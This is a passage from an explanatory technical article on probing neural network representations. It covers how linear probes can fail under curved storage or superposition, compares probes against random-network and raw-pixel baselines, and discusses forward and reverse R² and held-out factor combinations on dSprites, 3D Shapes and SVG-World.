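A gap can arise when the network stores a factor along a curve. Suppose two activations encode a factor's values as evenly spaced points on an arc of a circle, and a linear probe predicts the value from those activations. The table shows how much of the variance in the factor the probe explains.

| Arc | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Quarter circle | 99.9% |
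| Half circle | 98.6% |
| Three quarters of a circle | 90.4% |
| Full circle | 60.8% |

A flexible probe could explain nearly all the variance in every row, so its gap over the linear probe is under 2 points for a half circle, even though the path turns 180 degrees. A small gap shows that a linear probe reads the factor well, but the factor may still lie on a curve.

As with hue, the full-circle gap disappears if the target is the angle's sine and cosine. The problem in such cases is how the researcher encoded the target. Another example is a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Originally, non-linear probes could classify a square as empty, black or white, but linear probes couldn't. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes worked when the categories were empty, the current player's piece and the opponent's piece.

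The colour and ownership encodings differ by an exclusive-or. A piece is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if neither is true. A linear probe can therefore read ownership easily and still fail on colour. Before attributing such a failure to the representation, a researcher should try other natural encodings of the target with the same activations.

### More concepts than dimensions

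A linear probe can also fail when the network stores every concept linearly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) considers activations of the form y = Wz, where z lists the strength of every concept and each column of W is the direction in which the network adds one concept. Under superposition, there are more concepts than y has dimensions, so many values of z give the same y, and no linear map can recover every z.

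Recovery is still possible if only a few concepts are present at a time, because a non-linear method can look for the sparsest z that explains the activations. The following example has two activations and three concepts, of which at most two are present at a time. Concept 1 adds (0.6, 0.6) to the activations, concept 2 adds (1, 0) and concept 3 adds (0, 1).

| Concepts present | Activations | Concept 1 present? | Sum of activations | Sum above 1.1? |
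|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | no | 0 | no |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | yes | 1.2 | yes |
| 2 | (1, 0) | no | 1 | no |
| 3 | (0, 1) | no | 1 | no |
| 1 and 2 | (1.6, 0.6) | yes | 2.2 | yes |
| 1 and 3 | (0.6, 1.6) | yes | 2.2 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | (1, 1) | no | 2 | yes |

All seven points are different, so a lookup table can identify the concepts from the activations. But no linear classifier can detect concept 1 correctly in every row, because (1, 1) lies inside the triangle formed by the three points where concept 1 is present. If concepts 2 and 3 never occur together in the data, the rule "the sum is above 1.1" makes no errors on that data, just as a linear rule can fit exclusive-or when one combination is missing.

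Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compare how many activations the two kinds of recovery require. With k of d concepts present, sparse non-linear recovery requires on the order of k log(d/k) activations, while linear recovery requires on the order of (k²/log k) × log(d/k). For a million concepts with 100 present, these expressions give about 920 and 20,000. A typical language model layer has 4,096 activations, which is between the two. The formulas omit constant factors, but the factor for sparse recovery was about 2 in the paper's simulations, so 4,096 activations would still be enough for sparse recovery.

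Their main experiments use synthetic data. They draw the strength of each active concept uniformly between 0 and 1 and mix the concepts with a random matrix. The task is to predict whether concept 1 is above 0.5. In training, concept 1 appears only with concepts from the first half of the list. In the shifted test set, it always appears with concepts from the second half. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this test set.

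With up to 500 concepts, a linear probe reached 83% on the shifted test set. Sparse coding, which solves a small optimisation problem for each example, reached 92% when it learned the concept directions and about 97% when given the true ones. A separate experiment used 100 concepts, 10 of them active, and 47 activations. With at least 1,000 training examples, the linear probe scored 68% and sparse coding with learned directions scored 88%. With many thousands of concepts, sparse coding could no longer learn the directions well and did worse than the linear probe.

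These results show that superposition can make a linear probe fail, but not how often this happens in real networks. On eight text-classification tasks, sparse coding with learned directions averaged 95.8% on activations from Gemma-2-2B, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe. On the smaller Pythia-70M, the averages were 92.4% and 92.2%. These tests didn't withhold any concept combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public language benchmark does.

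Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to find sparse concepts in a single pass, and these failed on the shifted data too. They attribute the failure to the single-pass method in the conference proceedings abstract, but to the learned concept directions in an updated version of the paper. In both versions, they say that linear probes can fail under superposition.

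Whether superposition is likely on dSprites depends on how one counts the concepts. If each factor is a single number, there are only five concepts, which easily fit into most layers. If each value of each factor is a separate yes-or-no feature, there are 3 + 6 + 40 + 32 + 32 = 113 concepts, of which exactly five are true in any image. A representation with fewer than 113 dimensions can't give them all linearly independent directions. A linear classifier may then be poor at identifying individual positions, even if a linear regression predicts position well.

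Generated images also make it easy to withhold combinations of factors. Mahon and colleagues removed selected pairings of shape and size from training, then tested their probes on those pairings. With β-VAE on 3D Shapes, the flexible probe's chance-adjusted score for predicting both factors fell from 99.9% on a random split to 14.8%, and the linear probe scored zero. On dSprites, both probes scored zero. But the autoencoders hadn't trained on the missing pairings either, so the representation could have caused the failures. A researcher could isolate the probe by training the network on every combination of factors and withholding the pairings only from the probes. A second linear probe, trained on every pairing, would then show whether any linear rule fits them all. If it succeeds, the first linear probe failed because of the gap in its training data. If it fails but a flexible probe trained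 on the same data succeeds, possible causes include superposition, curved storage and the wrong target.

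## Comparing probes with random networks and raw pixels

A linear probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Two baselines help detect this, an untrained copy of the network with random weights and the raw pixels. If a probe does as well on either baseline as on the trained network, its score is not evidence that training made the factor easier to read.

Control tasks address the worry that a flexible probe may learn the task itself. Kutluozen and colleagues extend this worry to the network. A wide network, trained or not, computes many non-linear features of the image, so even a linear probe on it is very flexible.

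Even if a probe beats both baselines, changing the activations along its direction may also change other concepts. Mueller and colleagues found features in language models that scored well on standard measures of how cleanly features separate concepts, but adjusting one feature often affected several concepts.

### Why enough random features make a factor readable

A random feature is a fixed non-linear function of the picture with randomly drawn parameters, such as a ReLU unit with random weights. Let ψ_ω(x) be the feature with parameters ω, and suppose that a factor z(x) equals a weighted average over all possible features:

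z(x) = average over ω of β(ω)ψ_ω(x).

A network with d random features contains a sample of d terms from this average. A linear probe that weights each feature in proportion to its β(ω) computes the sample mean, so its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

Kutluozen and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let K be the largest absolute value that a feature can take, and let R be an upper limit on the root mean square of β. The expected squared error is then at most K²R²/d for one factor and kK²R²/d for k factors together. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the total error exceeds ε is at most the expected error divided by ε. This chance is no more than δ if

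d ≥ kK²R²/(εδ).

For example, five independent factors, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, have a total variance of about 0.42, so a total error of ε = 0.05 means the probe explains 88% of that variance. With K = 1 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 4,000 features for R = 2 and 100,000 for R = 10.

R makes "sufficiently smooth" precise. Two nearly identical pictures have nearly identical features, so if their factor values are far apart, the probe needs large weights to distinguish them, and R is large. This happens with the lookalike ellipses in dSprites, whose orientations have almost opposite sines and cosines. The theorem applies in principle, but it could require an enormous number of features.

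Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, prove that random features can fail even when the target is a single ReLU unit. For inputs drawn from a normal distribution in d dimensions, random features cannot approximate some single ReLU units well unless the number of features or the size of the probe's weights grows exponentially with d. Ordinary gradient-based training can learn such units easily, so random features are not a substitute for training in general.

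The bound also guarantees only that good probe weights exist, not that a researcher will find them with a limited number of pictures. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks are wide enough for the effect to matter. On SVG-World, the multi-object benchmark that Kutluozen and colleagues built, a probe on 768 activations of DINOv3 explained 91% of the variance in object positions when the network was pretrained and 66% when its weights were random, so random features accounted for much of the variance explained, but not all of it.

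Training itself can also make concepts linearly readable. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) prove in *I Predict Therefore I Am* that, under certain conditions, training a language model to predict the next word makes its activations an approximately linear function of the log-probabilities of the underlying concepts.

### Forward R² on the benchmarks

Forward R², the usual probe score, is the share of variance in the factors that a linear function of the activations explains. Kutluozen and colleagues measured it on 20,000 pictures from each benchmark, using half to fit the probes and half to test them. They compared DINOv3 with CLIP, a vision network trained to match pictures with captions. The table uses their main encoding, which leaves out shape. The random values are averages over five sets of random weights.

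| Input to the probe | dSprites | 3D Shapes | MPI3D-realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, pretrained | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| DINOv3, random | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| CLIP, pretrained | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| CLIP, random | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Raw pixels, 32 × 32 | 0.496 | 0.998 | 0.636 |

On 3D Shapes, a probe on pretrained DINOv3 does no better than a probe on a network with random weights, and both do slightly worse than a probe on the pixels of a small copy of the image. A forward R² of 0.96 on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a network learned anything about floors, walls or objects.

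The task is so easy because of how the pictures are laid out. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, suggest that a model can predict most factors in 3D Shapes from a fixed spot, because the floor, the walls and the object hardly move. If the colours are fully saturated, a linear function of one pixel's red, green and blue values explains more than 99% of the variance in the sine and cosine of its hue, so a probe needs only one well-placed pixel for each of the three hues.

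A low score on 3D Shapes would still be informative, because it would mean the network had made an easy factor harder to read. For example, a pretrained ResNet-50 scored 0.88, compared with 0.99 for the same architecture with random weights. 3D Shapes can also still be used to test whether a linear head can predict a label from true concepts, since that test doesn't use the images.

dSprites gives a less tidy result. Pretraining raises DINOv3's score from 0.16 to 0.42, so it does make the factors more readable than random weights do. But a probe on the pixels scores 0.496. The comparison isn't quite even, because the pixel probe has 3,072 inputs and the DINOv3 probe has 768, although the three colour channels of a black-and-white picture are copies of each other. Still, there is no sign that DINOv3 makes these factors more linearly readable than they were in the picture.

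A rough calculation shows why the pixel probe stops near 0.5. Suppose it finds the horizontal position by multiplying each pixel by its horizontal coordinate, measured from the centre, and summing. The sum is the shape's position times its area, so the probe overestimates the distance from the centre for large shapes and underestimates it for small ones. The six scales in dSprites run from 0.5 to 1, so this method can explain at most 84% of the variance in position, even when all the shapes are squares. Total white area predicts scale almost perfectly. If the probe can't predict the two orientation columns at all, the average over the five columns is about 0.53. Differences in area between squares, ellipses and hearts would lower it further. The pixel probe is misspecified in a familiar way, because the quantity it computes contains a product of two factors.

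### Reverse R² and its ceiling

Forward R² measures whether the factors can be found somewhere in the activations. It doesn't measure how much of the activations' variation they account for. Kutluozen and colleagues measure this by running the regression the other way, using a linear map to predict the activations f(x) from the factors z(x):

reverse R² = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖².

W and μ are the weights and constants that give the best fit. The score is the share of the activations' total variance that a linear function of the factors explains.

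The idea comes from a neuroscience paper, *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), which compares vision networks with a part of the macaque brain that helps to recognise objects. Researchers usually test how well a network predicts the neurons' responses. Muzellec and Kar also tested how well the neurons predict the network's units. Even networks that explained about 50% of the variance in neural responses often contained units that the neurons couldn't predict. By contrast, predictions between monkeys were about equally good in both directions.

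A simple case shows how far forward and reverse R² can differ. Suppose a representation contains k uncorrelated factors, each with variance 1, beside M other features that are uncorrelated with the factors and with each other and have variance s². A probe can simply copy the factors, so forward R² is 1. But the factors account for only k of the total variance of k + s²M, so

reverse R² = k/(k + s²M).

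With five factors and 763 other features, the factors account for 0.40 of the variance if s² = 0.01 and less than 0.01 if s² = 1. Kutluozen and colleagues compare the second kind of representation to a kernel machine, which expands its input into a very large set of non-linear features. They call the opposite extreme, where the factors account for nearly all of the variance, a linear world model.

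Reverse R² has an upper limit below 1 when the activations vary in more directions than the factors. A linear map from r independent factor columns can only produce predictions in r directions, and no r directions contain more variance than the top r principal components. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances of the components, the ceiling is

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

Dividing reverse R² by C_r gives the share of the ceiling that the factors reach.

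Spectral concentration measures whether the factors occupy the leading directions, regardless of how much variance those directions have. The researcher takes the top r components, rescales each to a variance of 1, and averages the share of each that is a linear function of the factors. The table shows all the measures for the example above, with k = 5 and M = 763.

| Variance of each other feature | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
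|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0016 | 0.0065 | 25% | 0 |

In the third row, the factors account for barely 1% of the variance but reach 100% of the ceiling, because each still accounts for more of it than any single competitor. This is a good reason to report both reverse R² and the share of the ceiling, as Kutluozen and colleagues do.

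The table also shows that reverse R² depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying one feature by ten doesn't change what an unpenalised linear probe can predict, but it multiplies that feature's variance by a hundred. On SVG-World, putting all of DINOv3's activations on the same scale changed reverse R² by less than 0.01, so differences in scale don't explain the results there.

### A simulation with known factors

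To check the measures, Kutluozen and colleagues built a small system they fully controlled. They drew two factors uniformly between −1 and 1 and passed them through 256 random cosine waves and then a ReLU network. They left one version of the network untrained and trained two others, together with a linear readout, to predict the factors. One of the two was trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights.

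| Network with 1,024 features | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained, without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Random | about 1 | about 0.2 |

Once the networks had about 100 features, reverse R² distinguished them but forward R² did not. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay matters because a readout needs large weights to recover a factor from a direction with little variance. Penalising those weights favours storing the factors in the directions with the most variance. The network with weight decay was still non-linear in its input.

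In theory, reverse R² should approach zero for a random network as unrelated variation accumulates, but here it levelled off near 0.2. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this to the network's finite width. The input may also contribute, because a linear function of the two factors already explains 25% of the variance in the 256 cosine waves. A random network could therefore score about 0.2 just by preserving some of the input's structure.

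Spectral concentration did less well in this test. For the random network, it rose from 0.16 with four features to 0.71 with 1,024, while both trained networks stayed close to 1 at every width. The simulation trained its networks to output exactly the factors that the measures test. DINOv3 and CLIP are not trained to do that, so a reverse R² near 1 is not a realistic target for them.

### Random networks with high reverse R²

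On the controlled benchmarks, random networks often have a much higher reverse R² than pretrained ones.

| Benchmark | Network | Reverse R², pretrained | Reverse R², random | Share of ceiling, pretrained | Share of ceiling, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DINOv3 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| | CLIP | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| | CLIP | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
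| MPI3D-realistic | DINOv3 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| | CLIP | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the images. With one object against a plain background, a few factors account for much of the variation in the pixels. A random network whose representation stays close to its input therefore scores highly without having learned anything.

This explanation fits 3D Shapes well, where the raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84. It fits dSprites less well, because the pixels score only 0.21 and random DINOv3 scores 0.61. The random network must also discard much of the pixel variation that isn't linear in the factors. Its participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², is 1.9, so its activations vary in roughly two directions.

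Random DINOv3 may respond mainly to how much of the picture is white, which depends strongly on scale. That would also fit its forward R² of 0.16, since a probe that explained 80% of the variance in scale and nothing else would average 0.16 over the five columns. If so, a network that reveals one factor has a reverse R² almost seven times as high as a network that reveals several. Separate scores for each factor would test this.

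On more complex pictures, however, DINOv3 has a higher reverse R² after pretraining than with random weights. The values are 0.19 and 0.02 on SVG-World, and 0.17 and 0.07 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretraining adds structure aligned with the factors but leaves the networks far from a linear world model.

The pixel baseline weakens the first part of that conclusion. On SVG-World, raw pixels have a forward R² of 0.995, higher than any network's, and a reverse R² of 0.17, close to pretrained DINOv3's 0.19. They also reach 42% of their ceiling, compared with 31% for DINOv3. Pretraining preserves or restores more of this structure than random weights do, but the scores don't show that it creates structure the image lacked.

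Forward and reverse R² can also move in opposite directions as networks grow. Between the smallest and largest DINOv3 models that Kutluozen and colleagues tested on SVG-World, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. A larger network may represent the factors more accurately while also representing many other things.

### What high and low scores can support

Reverse R² is the share of a representation's variance that the encoded factors explain linearly, so a low score rules out a representation that the factors dominate linearly. Pretrained DINOv3 scores 0.11 on 3D Shapes, which means the variance the factors don't explain linearly is about eight times as large as the variance they do.

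A network with a low linear-probe score may still store a factor along a curve, in a direction with little variance, or in a direction that overlaps with those of other factors. Linear probes can also score high on raw pixels, so a high score on a network's activations doesn't show that the network learned the factors.

Both readings apply only to the factors the researcher included, under the encoding the researcher chose. The next table gives the reverse R² of each pretrained network minus that of its random version, under the three encodings described earlier. A positive number means the pretrained network scores higher.

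| Benchmark | Network | Main encoding | Ordinal | Main plus one-hot shape and other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DINOv3 | −0.516 | −0.398 | −0.287 |
| | CLIP | +0.077 | +0.097 | +0.128 |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 | −0.559 | +0.075 | −0.094 |
| | CLIP | −0.754 | −0.073 | −0.492 |
| MPI3D-realistic | DINOv3 | −0.213 | −0.344 | −0.478 |
| | CLIP | +0.057 | −0.213 | −0.418 |

For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, the gap changes from −0.559 to +0.075 with the same pictures and activations. Hue probably accounts for much of the change. If activations follow hue around a circle, the sine and cosine of hue explain all of their variance. A scaled index explains only 61% of the variance in the sine and none in the cosine, or 30% overall. Three of the six factors in 3D Shapes are hues, so a random network that mostly passes on the colours loses much of its score under the ordinal encoding.

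The scores also depend on whether the encoding includes shape, which the main encoding omits and the last column adds. Adding variables to the encoding can't reduce the share of variance that a linear map explains, apart from small errors on held-out pictures, so random DINOv3 must still score at least about 0.67 on 3D Shapes. The gap is −0.094, so pretrained DINOv3 must score at least 0.57, up from 0.11. Shape alone therefore accounts for nearly half of the pretrained network's variance on this benchmark. The pretrained network scored low under the main encoding largely because that encoding omits shape, the factor the network varies with most.

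In four of the six combinations of network and benchmark, the gap has the same sign under all three encodings. Kutluozen and colleagues warn against using reverse R² to rank networks by quality, and say a comparison is defined only once the factors and their encoding are fully specified.

### The checkerboard of held-out combinations

Another way to test a successful probe is to withhold some combinations of factor values while fitting it. Kutluozen and colleagues took the two factors with the most values in each benchmark, laid their combinations out as a grid, and removed every other cell in a checkerboard pattern. They fitted the probe on the remaining cells, which covered every value of both factors but only half of the pairs, and then tested it on the missing pairs.

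| Benchmark | DINOv3, pretrained | DINOv3, random | CLIP, pretrained | CLIP, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| MPI3D-realistic | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

These scores are all within 0.01 of the forward R² on an ordinary split. The probes still work with the missing pairs, but so do the probes on random networks, so passing the test isn't evidence of learned structure either.

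The checkerboard test is also mild, because every missing cell has neighbours in the training data that differ by one step in a single factor, so the probe only has to fill small gaps. On dSprites, the two factors are orientation and one of the positions. Each half of the orientation range still appears with each half of the position range, so the training data still contain every combination of the binary concepts. The test therefore can't reveal the kind of error that a linear classifier makes on exclusive-or when a whole combination is missing.

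Larger gaps in the training data hurt performance more. Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on dSprites, 3D Shapes, MPI3D and a set of generated faces. In one test, they removed a corner of the grid, such as particular combinations of high values, and in another, they removed every value above a threshold. Performance generally fell, and when a factor went beyond its training range, the models tended to predict values closer to the average. 3D Shapes was again easier than the other benchmarks. Models partly succeeded on its new combinations, but their performance dropped sharply beyond the training range.

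Most of these experiments trained or fine-tuned the whole network on the restricted pictures, so they don't isolate the probe. But one check suggests that the representation mattered. Schott and colleagues replaced the representation with the true factors, changing only their order and signs, and a small network then recovered the factors with an R² of at least 0.99 on the held-out pictures.

Kutluozen and colleagues also tried larger gaps, on cartoon faces with one visual style. When they fitted a probe on a limited range of face sizes and tested it outside that range, pretrained DINOv3 scored 0.96 and the random version scored 0.20. For skin hue, both had a negative R², which is worse than always predicting the average. A probe's success on one factor therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will extrapolate on another, even within the same network.

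### Limits of the evidence

Kutluozen and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the networks and factors they tested. They note that their measures give too little weight to factors in sparse, overlapping or low-variance directions. Some of their SVG-World and CelebA results use a fixed weight penalty, which affects random networks more because those networks' activations vary less.

The paper is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it, and no published reply is known. Its code is public. The most useful additions for dSprites and 3D Shapes would be separate forward and reverse scores for each factor, and a version of the checkerboard that withholds whole concept combinations.
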